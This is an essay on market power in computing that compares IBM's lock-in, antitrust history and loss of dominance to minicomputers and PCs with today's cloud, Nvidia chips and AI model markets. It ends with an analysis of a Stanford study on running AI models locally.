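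AI may also violate the assumption that research costs every company the same. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. The leader would pay less than its rivals for each improvement, and its advantage could grow until it was the only company left. IBM had no comparable loop, because a better mainframe helped its engineers only a little in designing the next. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company makes this loop the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve it.

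## Lock-in and the law

High fixed costs explain why few companies could build a rival to IBM's System/360. They do not explain why a customer would turn down a rival that was cheaper and just as good. For that, the cost of moving matters. Suppose a customer pays P a year for a system, plans T years ahead and would have to spend K to move to another. A rival that is cheaper by a fraction d is worth the trouble only if:

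d × P × T > K

A company that pays its supplier $1 million a year, plans five years ahead and would need to spend $2 million rewriting its programs to switch will stay unless a rival is more than 40% cheaper. Its supplier can therefore charge well above the rival's price without losing it. A company that pays $100 million a year, with the same planning period and rewriting cost, will switch for a saving of half a per cent. Lock-in depends on the customer's size as well as on the technology.

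### What tied customers to System/360

The software that customers wrote for themselves tied them to IBM. The machines did little to keep them there. According to *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (Langlois, 2024), most customers leased their machines, so they had no money sunk in old equipment, and IBM routinely resold returned machines abroad.

Before System/360, IBM's own computer lines were incompatible, so a customer who outgrew one often had to rewrite its programs whichever supplier it chose, and rivals could compete on nearly equal terms. With System/360, a bank could start with a small model, move to a large one and keep most of its programs, which removed this opening for rivals. IBM planned one operating system, OS/360, for the whole family, but ended up supplying a lighter one, DOS/360, for smaller machines. Packaged software barely existed, so large users employed their own programmers,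 and every payroll or accounts program they wrote added to K.

In 1970 IBM brought out System/370, which ran System/360 programs, so customers could modernise without rewriting their software. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) note that this move can be read either as maintaining a barrier against rivals or as protecting investments that customers valued. Both readings fit the facts, because customers who stayed with IBM could keep using their programs, while those who left had to rewrite them.

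Makers of incompatible machines survived mainly where customers had unusual needs. Bresnahan and Greenstein mention NCR in banking and retail, Honeywell and Univac in the federal government, and Control Data in heavy scientific calculation.

### Plug-compatible equipment

Customers could also buy from IBM's competitors without leaving System/360. A System/360 processor connected to its disk drives, tape units and printers in a standard way, which other companies could study and copy. By the end of the 1960s, firms such as Telex and Memorex were selling "plug-compatible" equipment that could replace IBM's own, usually at a lower price. In 1975 Amdahl, a company whose founder had been a chief designer of System/360, began shipping processors that ran IBM's software. For a customer who bought these products, K was close to zero.

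IBM fought back in 1971 by offering customers 8% off the rent of disk and tape equipment if they agreed to keep it for one year, and 16% off for two years. Telex sued and won about $260 million in 1973, but lost on appeal in 1975.

The plug-compatible makers pushed down component prices, but IBM still decided when the connections and the operating system would change, leaving them to work out what was new and catch up. They also made System/360 a better buy, so a customer who could get cheap disk drives for an IBM machine had one less reason to consider Burroughs or Honeywell.

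IBM included software in the price of its machines, so it had no way to charge customers who ran that software on another company's hardware. This was a serious problem for IBM, and Langlois says it tried "somewhat futilely" to prevent such use with contract terms.

### Leaving a cloud provider

After investigating the cloud market for almost two years, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had up to 40% of British customers' cloud spending and significant market power. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) lists the problems as fees for moving data out, technical barriers between clouds, and the way Microsoft licenses its software.

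Amazon's long-standing US list prices for taking data out of its cloud are 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, so taking out a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs about $54,000. At the 2017 bulk price, the internet traffic alone would cost about $60. But keeping a petabyte in Amazon's standard storage costs over $20,000 a month, so the fee for leaving equals two or three months' storage. The fees are a much bigger obstacle for a customer who wants to use two clouds at once and send data back and forth every day.

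Proprietary services probably matter more. A program that relies on one provider's database, or on its permission system, which decides what each person and program may do, needs changes before it can run elsewhere. In November 2026 the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence about these permission systems and about Kubernetes (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Kubernetes is open-source software that manages programs across many servers, and all the big clouds support it. It is the nearest thing the cloud has to a plug-compatible standard, but no cloud provider controls it as IBM controlled System/360.

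Microsoft's licensing resembles IBM's old practice of supplying software with the machine. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charges customers who run the same software on Azure. A company that depends on that software therefore pays extra to use a rival's computers.

Customers accept spending commitments in return for a discount, much as they did with IBM's one- and two-year plans of 1971. A customer that moved before its contract ended would pay twice. The CMA does not include these commitments in its list of problems, which is somewhat reasonable because a commitment ends on a known date, while dependence on proprietary services tends to grow.

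AI could also weaken lock-in. Most of K in a move between clouds is programmers' time, and the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that time "at least to a degree". The reduction may be larger than that suggests, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. System/360 customers had no such help. But someone still has to test the rewritten system and take responsibility if it fails.

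### Chip software

CUDA is the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has offered it since 2007, free of charge and only for its own hardware. IBM similarly included software with its machines before 1969. But IBM's competitors could sell equipment that ran IBM's software unchanged, while no other company sells a chip that runs compiled CUDA programs unchanged. Nvidia's licence forbids reverse-engineering these programs to run them on other companies' chips. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, offers tools that convert the source code, which a programmer must then test and tune again.

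Many AI researchers never write CUDA directly. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that also works on other chips. But it is harder to run those chips at full speed, because engineers have spent years tuning CUDA libraries and have done less for the alternatives.

This locks in small buyers much more than large ones, by the formula. A hyperscaler that spends $10 billion a year on chips could spend $100 million on rewriting software and recover it in a year if its chip spending fell by 1%. A university group with a few dozen chips could not justify hiring even one engineer for this work. Google runs its own models on its TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Goldstein and Salib treat the TPU as a new entrant that challenges what had been close to a monopoly.

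Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so most of the demand comes from the buyers least tied to CUDA. IBM, by contrast, sold to thousands of organisations, few of which could have written their own operating system. CUDA probably protects Nvidia's sales to smaller customers, while Nvidia's hold on the hyperscalers depends more on having better chips than its competitors and enough of them to sell.

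### Changing models

A program usually reaches a hosted model by sending text to an address and getting text back. Several developers accept requests in nearly the same format, so a basic switch may involve changing the address, the model's name and an access key. Some products, such as the programming tool Cursor, combine models from several developers.

Customers nevertheless seem to switch less often than this suggests. In its mid-2025 update on the market for language models, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported that 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. The survey is over a year old, and the market changes quickly. The low rate of switching could equally mean that customers are content or that they are stuck.

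According to the same update, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo has an interest in that finding, but even a much smaller shift would be unlike anything in mainframes in the 1960s, when IBM's lead was never in doubt. The two results are compatible because most of the spending in a fast-growing market is new. A supplier can lose its lead while few of its existing customers leave, and lock-in protects its share only once growth slows.

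Experience with a model can also create a tie. A company that builds a product on a model learns how it fails, tunes its instructions to suit it and writes tests around its habits, and some of that work is useless with another model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse this in a theoretical model with one established developer, one company that builds on its technology, and a rival that arrives later. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the company learns from use:

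- If it learns little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything that helps people adapt its model, and lets the customer go when the rival arrives.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, because published tools and settings also make the rival's model easier to adopt.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer cuts the fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes too experienced with it to leave.

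The last case is a reason to be careful about treating price cuts as evidence of healthy competition. AI developers could be keeping prices low today to lock customers in. That depends on how much experience carries over from one model to another, which Xu and colleagues don't measure. When they let the experience carry over, the developer found it harder to keep its customer.

Agents and stored context probably make it harder to switch providers. An assistant with months of a person's conversations, or an agent with access to a company's files and a record of past work, is more useful than a new one, and the customer may not be able to take all of that along. Notion, which makes office software, built a feature for outside agents on Anthropic's Claude. If the provider also runs the agent, a customer who leaves has to rebuild more than a list of instructions. Shared standards for connecting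 agents to other software make switching easier, and the CMA reports that AWS and Microsoft are adopting them.

Bundles create a different kind of lock-in, because the customer stays for the other products. Microsoft is building AI assistants into the office programs that most British businesses already use, and the CMA wants customers to be able to combine those programs with other companies' AI. Adshead (2026) reports in *The £1,100 lock-in* that the responses to the CMA's inquiry included one from a parish council, the smallest unit of English local government. A body that size is unlikely to compare models and pay for one separately if its word processor comes with an adequate assistant, so a developer with a better model might never get a trial.

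### The government's cases against IBM

American authorities pursued IBM for nearly half a century. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not require customers who leased its punched-card machines to buy their cards from it as well. The Justice Department sued again in 1952, and the two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both accept. IBM agreed to:

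- end long-term leases, and offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to the leases;
- license its patents at reasonable rates;
- help competitors make punched cards until its own share was below half.

The first of these terms led to companies that bought IBM computers and leased them out more cheaply. Langlois argues that the term on patents had an unwelcome side effect, because IBM could avoid sharing its technology by making its own components and not selling them.

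In the late 1960s the Justice Department began to investigate IBM again. The company's lawyers warned its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., that continuing to supply software with the hardware would lead to an antitrust case. On 6 December 1968 IBM announced that it would change the practice, but the government sued anyway on 17 January 1969. In June IBM published separate prices for some programs, training and engineering help, and cut hardware prices by 3%. The operating system stayed free at first, so the plug-compatible makers could still rely on it. The case went on until 8 January 1982, when William Baxter, the head of the department's antitrust division, dropped it as "without merit".

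Tim Wu, a legal scholar who advised President Biden on competition, thinks these cases opened the industry because a dominant company is afraid to crush newcomers while antitrust enforcers are watching it. He credits the pressure on IBM with creating the independent software business and later keeping IBM from taking over the personal computer.

Langlois thinks that technology was the main reason IBM began to charge separately for software. Programming took a lot of labour and did not get cheaper with volume, so IBM could not go on writing everything its customers needed. Plug-compatible makers gave it another reason to charge. Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer involved in the decision, wrote that the 1956 decree was the "initial trigger", but that managers also had competitive reasons for separating the prices. Langlois also notes that a large packaged software industry appeared only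 with the personal computer.

The evidence on software is consistent with both views being partly right. Langlois makes a good case that IBM would eventually have priced its software separately, but accepts that the threat of a lawsuit may have sped this up. Even a few years' head start could have mattered a lot to the small software companies of 1970.

The law's effect on the personal computer is harder to establish. Langlois says that IBM let Microsoft and Intel control the key parts because hardly anybody foresaw how valuable those parts would become, and that the machine appeared just as IBM was enjoying its victory over the government. In fact, IBM designed the PC while the case was running and put it on sale in August 1981, five months before Baxter dropped the case. Langlois's main point does not depend on the timing, though, because a company that sees no value in a market has no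 reason to enter it, whether or not it fears the law.

Many who have written about the case had a stake in it. Franklin Fisher, whose books defend IBM, was the company's chief economic witness, and Richard DeLamarter, who wrote an account hostile to IBM, had worked on the case at the Justice Department. Langlois gave the paper as a conference address for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets.

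### Rules and cases in late 2026

Regulators in Europe and Britain have concentrated on the cloud and on Microsoft's software, not on AI models or chips.

| Authority | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Markets Act | AWS and Azure | Designated on 8 December, with six months to comply |
| European Commission | Whether the Digital Markets Act suits cloud services | Investigation open |
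| EU Data Act | All providers of cloud services in the EU | In force; charges for switching due to end on 12 January 2027 |
| CMA | AWS and Microsoft's cloud | Voluntary changes; CMA wants more |
| CMA | Microsoft's business software | Special status proposed; decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Partnerships between cloud and AI companies | Staff report of January 2025, without charges |

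The Digital Markets Act puts a list of duties on very large "gatekeeper" platforms, without the Commission having to prove that they have broken any law. The Commission had never designated a cloud service, because the act's normal test has a threshold of 45 million users a month, and cloud providers mostly sell to businesses whose users are hard to count. It therefore opened special investigations in November 2025. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission based its decision partly on lock-in, since proprietary features make it hard for customers to switch, and that it thinks investment in AI is strengthening the position of AWS and Azure.

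The process took under 13 months, while the IBM suit took 13 years and ended without a result. But a quick decision is useful only if the duties are right for the cloud. AWS and Azure will have to let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and must not hinder them from switching between software offered on their clouds. Kirkwood notes that few of the act's other articles suit cloud services, which is why the remaining investigation matters. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon has said it will go to court and that Microsoft complains the Commission ignored Google. Microsoft has a point about the trend, since Google has lately been gaining share of the world cloud market from Amazon.

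Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has limited the notice a cloud customer must give before leaving to two months, and it normally allows 30 days for the move itself. Until January 2027, providers may charge customers only what a switch costs them. After that they may charge nothing for switching, but they may still pass on the cost of data traffic to customers who use two clouds side by side.

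Britain has relied on the cloud companies to make changes voluntarily. The independent group that ran the CMA's cloud investigation recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on them. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to start that process. The companies had offered to waive data fees for at least 180 days for customers who are leaving, to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds, and to build direct links between their data centres. IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* reports that Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have a real impact. In October the CMA reviewed the changes and concluded that both companies could do more.

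This is a fair test of Wu's policeman, the idea that the threat of enforcement restrains a company. The CMA can still open a formal case, and AWS and Microsoft changed their terms under threat of one, as IBM did in 1968. The CMA saw movement on fees and technical barriers but no material progress on Microsoft's licences, which give Microsoft a continuing advantage over its rivals. A threat seems to work best on practices that a company loses little by giving up. The CMA has since opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area.

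In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partner's cloud, and that such deals could make it harder for them to change provider. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In these deals the locked-in customer is the AI developer, though both developers have since spread their work over several clouds.

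Goldstein and Salib argue that governments should do nothing about market power in AI models, at least for now, because the industry is competitive and the prospect of some market power encourages innovation. Their argument does not cover clouds or chips. Xu and colleagues warn that forced openness can backfire. In their economic model, if a government makes a developer publish everything that would help people adapt its AI model, the developer may give up on keeping its customers and raise its fee immediately, which can leave customers worse off. This result disappears in some versions where experience carries over between AI models, so a regulator would need to know how much experience carries over before relying on either conclusion.

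## How IBM lost its hold on computing

Lock-in discouraged IBM's customers from leaving, but it did not affect people who had never been IBM customers. A laboratory buying its first computer had no old programs to rewrite, so it could choose another supplier at almost no extra cost. Bresnahan and Greenstein base their explanation of IBM's decline on such buyers. GE and RCA competed with IBM directly in mainframes and gave up. The companies that eventually broke IBM's hold sold minicomputers to engineers and microcomputers to hobbyists, who did not need IBM's software and could manage without its service staff. The machines improved until businesses could use them too, and by then the newcomers had their own suppliers, software and revenue. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry.

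### Minicomputers for engineers

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was the most successful early example. Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson, engineers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, founded it in 1957 with venture capital. By 1965 it was mass-producing the PDP-8 for $18,000, about six weeks' rent on a typical leased computer of the time. Langlois (2021) writes in *Disintermediation* that the minicomputer makers kept to scientific and technical work and avoided confronting IBM, partly on purpose.

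Buyers used minicomputers to control factories, collect laboratory data and handle communications. Computer makers also sold them to other manufacturers, which built them into products such as circuit testers and added their own software. A small computer company could therefore reach many more markets than its staff understood.

Bell counted 91 American companies or divisions that tried to make minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. His list, which a website has republished as *91 US minicomputer company attempts from 1968 to 1982*, gives the fate of each. The entries add up to 92, and the 1982 in the title seems to be a mistake for 1972.

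| Who tried | Attempts | Grew quickly | Shrank or found a niche | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that stayed independent | 49 | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| Start-ups that merged with larger firms | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Existing computer companies | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Companies from other industries | 25 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 92 | 7 | 15 | 70 |

The two independent start-ups that grew quickly were Data General and Prime. Former DEC engineers started Data General in 1968 and designed a simple machine around integrated circuits, which let them charge less than anyone else. DEC did not respond until 1970, but it soon won back the market with the PDP-11. According to Bell, nobody founded a significant minicomputer company after 1972. The new market was open to almost anyone for about five years and then became concentrated too, with DEC as the largest company.

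IBM had no conventional minicomputer until 1977. Bell thinks it was busy with System/360, and that the antitrust suit may have made it less aggressive. By then DEC was about to launch the VAX, a machine powerful enough for business work, and many people at IBM correctly forecast that DEC would try to take their customers.

IBM responded to DEC's VAX with the 4300 series. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes it as a compromise between IBM's divisions. The mainframe division insisted on keeping some mainframe technology, while the designers gave up full compatibility to fit in newer features. The 4300 cost less than a mainframe but more than a VAX, and most buyers chose something else.

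### Microcomputers for hobbyists

In 1969 a Japanese firm, Busicom, asked Intel to make a set of special chips for a calculator. Ted Hoff, the Intel engineer in charge, thought the design was too complicated and suggested one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to many jobs. That chip became the first microprocessor, and Intel sold its successors to anyone who wanted them.

One buyer was Ed Roberts, who ran a small electronics firm in Albuquerque and was deep in debt. Intel's 8080 processor had a list price of $360, but Roberts got it for $75 by ordering in volume, so his firm could sell a computer kit, the Altair 8800, for $379. In January 1975 the Altair appeared on the cover of *Popular Electronics*. Roberts had promised the bank 400 sales and received about 4,000 orders.

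The Altair was a box with lights and switches that came without software, a keyboard or a screen. Roberts's firm was too small to supply them, but the machine had slots for extra circuit boards, so other small firms and hobbyists made what was missing. Langlois argues that personal computers became open systems because no company in the field could afford to build a complete one.

Apple packaged the same technology for people who did not want to assemble a computer. Its Apple II went on sale in 1977, and two years later the first spreadsheet program, VisiCalc, gave offices a reason to buy one. Apple's revenue rose from $750,000 in 1977 to $335 million in 1981. At first, large firms had seen little potential in this market. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first machines, had offered the idea to his employer, Hewlett-Packard, which turned it down. Until 1979 IBM had no commercial reason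 to be interested either, because the buyers were hobbyists and game players.

### The IBM PC

IBM noticed the change soon after personal computers began to appear in offices. A small group in Boca Raton, Florida, had been studying every small computer on sale, and in 1980 its leader, William Lowe, persuaded IBM's top managers to enter the market. They protected the group from the other divisions, let it ignore IBM's usual methods, and gave it a year to produce a machine.

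The IBM group developing the PC bought most of the parts from other companies, including the processor from Intel and the disk drives from Tandon. Microsoft, then a firm of about 32 people, supplied the operating system and kept the right to license it to other computer makers. IBM published many of the technical details so that other companies could make add-ons and software, and it sold the PC through Sears and a chain of computer shops.

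The official sales forecast for the PC was a little over 200,000. The group kept the figure no higher than the number of IBM installations in the world because it thought a higher one would sound absurd to senior managers. IBM sold several million of the first models. By 1984 the PC division had more than $4 billion in revenue, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

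IBM's main protection against copies of its PC was the BIOS, a small program that connects the hardware to the operating system. IBM held the copyright, but Compaq and then others wrote programs that did the same job without copying IBM's code. Buyers could then run PC software on cheaper machines. IBM's share of PC-compatible computers from American suppliers fell from 65% in 1985 to 48% in 1986, according to *External Economies and Economic Progress* (1992), an earlier article by Langlois.

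IBM tried to regain control in April 1987 with a new line, the PS/2. Its new internal connection, or bus, belonged to IBM and did not accept existing expansion cards. Most customers preferred the old design. In 1988 nine rivals, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, agreed on their own bus that accepted the old cards, and IBM eventually dropped its version. IBM later sold its PC division to the Chinese company Lenovo.

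Few people expected this. In October 1984 Bell wrote that IBM would "consistently win", partly because of its size and partly because it regarded all forms of computing as its market. IBM's share had begun to fall steeply by the middle of the next year. Bell knew the industry about as well as anyone, so confident forecasts about who will control AI deserve some suspicion.

### Why seeing the PC coming was not enough

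Bresnahan and colleagues reject the common explanations that IBM failed in PCs because its managers were slow or because they feared cheap machines would take sales from expensive ones. IBM entered in time and did everything a good start-up would have done. It also had little to fear at first, because in 1980 nobody could replace a mainframe with a PC.

They argue instead that the two businesses damaged each other by belonging to the same company, a problem that economists call diseconomies of scope. The argument has four steps:

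1. Some assets belong to a company as a whole, however it arranges its divisions. IBM's reputation is the main example.
2. The old and new markets need different things from that asset. Mainframe customers valued reliability and predictable upgrades. PC buyers wanted cheap machines quickly, and wanted them to work with other companies' products.
3. The managers of each division try to shape the asset to suit their own market, and no system of pay and promotion can make them care only about the company as a whole.
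4. Senior managers have to end the conflict, either by giving one side control or by imposing a compromise that suits neither perfectly.

The conflict at IBM began with the PCjr, a home computer that sold badly in 1984 and became an embarrassment. Faulty hard drives from a supplier later caused trouble in another model. Small PC firms often made mistakes like these, but IBM's mainframe managers feared that their customers would begin to doubt the company's large machines too. The sales force complained separately that it earned no commission on PCs sold at Sears.

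In 1983 the PC division lost its direct line to IBM's chief executive, and in January 1985 another division took over its sales to dealers. New models then had to pass through IBM's normal committees, so they arrived later than competitors' machines and cost more. The PS/2 came out of this process. Mainframe managers liked its new bus because it would help PCs reach data on large computers, but few PC buyers needed that yet.

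Internal conflict clearly slowed IBM down, but it is harder to show that independence would have saved the PC division. Rivals had already copied the BIOS by 1985, and IBM's agreement with Microsoft had left Microsoft free to sell its operating system to them from the start. IBM probably lost its best chance to control the standard when it signed that agreement. IBM might still have remained the largest seller, since Dell later became the leading PC maker without controlling any key component.

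Bresnahan and colleagues also rely on only two cases, IBM and Microsoft. Microsoft won the market for web browsers in the 1990s but gained little from search, online shopping or social networks. They accept that nobody knows whether IBM's managers made a careful calculation in 1985 or gave in to the stronger side. Mainframe sales were booming, which made the mainframe managers hard to refuse.

### Divided technical leadership

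IBM designed the processors, the operating system and most other parts of its mainframes, so a full competitor had to match all of them. In the PC industry, Intel led in processors, Microsoft in operating systems and a changing group of companies in the computers themselves. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this divided technical leadership. It makes entry easier because a newcomer needs to be good at only one part and can buy the rest.

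Bell described how little it took to start a company making microcomputer systems in 1984. The founders needed a part-time president with a spreadsheet, someone to buy circuit boards and put them together, a programmer to load a version of the Unix operating system, and one or two helpers.

Divided leadership also makes each leader vulnerable to its suppliers. Microsoft worked with IBM on a new operating system, OS/2, then turned to its own competing product, Windows. Microsoft and Intel also encouraged the nine companies that rejected IBM's new bus. Both sold to the clone makers as well as to IBM, so neither had a reason to help IBM regain control.

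Easier entry produced few platforms. Dozens of companies assembled PCs because it took little upfront money, but designing a processor or an operating system had a high fixed cost. Software writers also preferred to write for the most common combination of processor and operating system, which gave customers another reason to choose it. By the early 1990s, the only important alternative to PCs with Microsoft's software and Intel-compatible chips was Apple's Macintosh, which had a small share of the market.

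Control therefore passed to Intel and Microsoft, which supplied the two parts that were hardest to replace, the processor and the operating system. Intel had once licensed other companies to make its processors, because computer makers wanted more than one source. It stopped in 1985, and AMD became its only serious competitor in compatible chips. Microsoft licensed its operating system to almost every PC maker, so it earned money whichever of them sold the most. Bresnahan and colleagues point out that Microsoft began to act like the owner of a closed standard only once it had one, while IBM tried to impose its bus after it had lost the power to do so.

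The United States had 35,000 computers in 1967. In 2000 alone, Americans bought 44 million PCs, and by then more than half of American households owned one. PC owners could choose their own programs and keep their own files, which few users of a 1960s mainframe could do, but two companies set the technical standards for most of the machines.

### The crash of the early 1990s

For most of the 1980s, PCs did IBM's mainframe business little harm. Mainframes, minicomputers, engineering workstations and PCs had mostly separate customers, so all four markets could grow at once. Then networks allowed companies to divide a job between desktop computers and a shared server, which could also be built from cheap microprocessors. The different kinds of machine became alternatives to one another. Bresnahan and Greenstein call the result a "competitive crash", because profits that had been safe for decades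 moved to other firms within a few years.

IBM lost $8 billion in 1993 and, unusually for the company, hired a chief executive from outside, Lou Gerstner. He sold hardware businesses that were losing money and turned the company towards software and services. DEC fared worse, although it had grown in the same way as the PC makers. It had tried to sell its own personal computer, the Rainbow, but abandoned it in 1987. By 1998 it was selling itself in pieces to buyers such as Intel and Compaq.

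Bresnahan and colleagues find that the main threat to IBM's mainframes came from minicomputers and workstations, about a decade after IBM entered the PC market. The mainframe survived, and IBM kept its lead in that market, which became a profitable niche worth much less than before. The usual story that the PC killed the mainframe is therefore too simple.

IBM still sells mainframes more than 60 years after System/360. 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM beats Q3 2026 estimates as Software drives revenue to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that mainframe revenue fell by 20% in the third quarter, as sales of the current generation faded. IBM's total revenue still beat analysts' expectations, with software contributing $7.8 billion, or 46%. Lock-in seems to have protected the mainframe business from direct rivals for decades, but it could not make new customers choose one.

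### Four conditions for dispersal

Four conditions let minicomputers and PCs spread computing beyond IBM's machines. They did not guarantee success to any one company, and 70 of the 92 minicomputer attempts failed. They also help explain why direct attacks on IBM went badly. RCA, for example, had the money to build large computers but offered them to customers IBM already served well.

1. **Key components were for sale to anyone.** Data General could buy integrated circuits, and Roberts could buy Intel's processor, even though both were tiny companies. If Intel had used its chips only in its own computers, hobbyists would have had to wait for another supplier. IBM made many of its own components and did not sell them, so its technology could not have started a new industry in this way.
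2. **IBM served some users badly.** Engineers wanted to control equipment and work directly with the computer. Hobbyists wanted a machine of their own, which IBM did not offer at a price they could pay. Neither group had to abandon IBM software to get what it wanted.
3. **A small machine was good enough for them.** The Altair was useless to a bank, but its buyers enjoyed building it and writing programs for it. The Apple II was far weaker than a mainframe and could still run a spreadsheet. If either group had needed mainframe performance from the start, the early machines would not have earned enough to pay for better ones.
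4. **The newcomers had time to improve before IBM could stop them.** DEC had about 20 years between its founding and the VAX. Personal computers had about five years between the Altair and IBM's decision to enter, and by then their makers had standard parts, software and customers in business. IBM's own PC then made the market much larger, and because it used parts that anyone could buy, its competitors benefited as well.

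## Running AI on machines that users own

A personal computing revolution in AI would need something like the four conditions that let minicomputers and PCs spread. The one researchers have studied in most detail is whether a small machine is good enough. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) put about a million questions to more than 20 models that can run on a personal machine.

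### The Stanford test

The group, based mainly at Stanford University, called a model local if it used no more than 20 billion parameters per token, even if the whole model was larger. Half the questions were real prompts to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions with known answers, and about 38,500 came from two academic benchmarks. The group ran the models on eight kinds of chip, including data-centre chips and Apple's M4 Max in a desktop Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

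The measure that gives the study its name is simple:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly on a chip drawing 200 watts scores 0.35 percentage points per watt. The table shows the best local pairing of model and chip in each year. The last column is the share of questions handled divided by the score.

| Year | Model | Chip | Questions handled | Points per watt | Average power |
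|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.079 | 293 watts |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.180 | 271 watts |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.418 | 171 watts |

The score rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues split the gain between models and chips as Tunguz does. The factor of 1.7 for chips is less certain than it looks. With Qwen3-14B, another local model, the same Mac scored only 0.169, which implies a draw of about 350 watts and a gain of 2.1 times since 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only part of its network for each token, so its design may explain some of the saving that the group attributes to the chip. The rise in the share of questions handled, from 23.2% to 71.3%, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on power readings.

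A score per watt also does not account for time. The group ran a small model on an iPhone 16 Pro, which drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question. The Mac drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds. The phone used less than half as much energy per question, but few people would wait ten times as long to save that much electricity.

Data-centre chips were more efficient than the Mac at the same work. Running the same Qwen3 models, Nvidia's B200 had 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt, and a SambaNova chip had up to 1.8 times. Because accuracy was the same on all the chips, these ratios reflect only differences in power draw. The B200 also finished sooner, so its accuracy per unit of energy was 1.6 to 2.3 times the Mac's.

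### How to read the 88.7%

The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions. The group counted a question as handled if any of the 20-odd models got it right. The best single model handled 71.3%, which is closer to what one person with one model would experience.

Counting only the best answer from many models inflates their combined score, especially on multiple-choice tests. One of the benchmarks, MMLU Pro, offers ten options per question. If twenty models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than chance, but the same effect helps explain how local models together beat the best commercial models on three of the four sets of questions. The researchers chose from more than 20 local models and only three commercial ones, and they accept that this explains the result.

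For chat, a language model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The reference came from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead in an online summary. Qwen3-235B scored 70% on general reasoning questions with known answers and GPT-5 scored 83%, so matching Qwen3-235B is easier than matching the best closed models. The chat test also seems unable to distinguish strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro won or tied 89.5% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 89.2%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, only 81.9%. The questions may have been too easy to show a difference, which would support the case for local models in everyday chat.

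Results on harder questions varied widely by subject. At least one local model could handle 99% of the chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but only 41% of the reasoning questions in that field.

The group sent each chip one question at a time, which is realistic for a personal machine but not for a data centre, where batching lets many users share a chip. With 64 requests at once, the B200 produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as it did with one. This made it about 31 times as energy-efficient as the Mac when running gpt-oss-120b. The gap of 1.4 times is therefore a fair comparison of the chip designs, but a poor guide to how much energy a provider and a laptop owner actually use.

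The group also simulated a system that sends easy questions to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre, which handled 16 requests at a time. If the system chose correctly 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. Most of that saving comes from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues say, and a cloud provider could run the same small models in batches. Their cost estimate uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The simulation is good evidence that many people pay for a bigger model than they need, but it provides little evidence on whether they should own the machine that runs it.

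### Good enough within a small power budget

Saad-Falcon and colleagues base their measure on the long rise in computing per watt, which Tunguz also uses to forecast local AI. In their account, PCs didn't have to outperform mainframes to succeed, but only to meet an individual's needs within the power that a personal device could supply. They think local AI is at a similar point.

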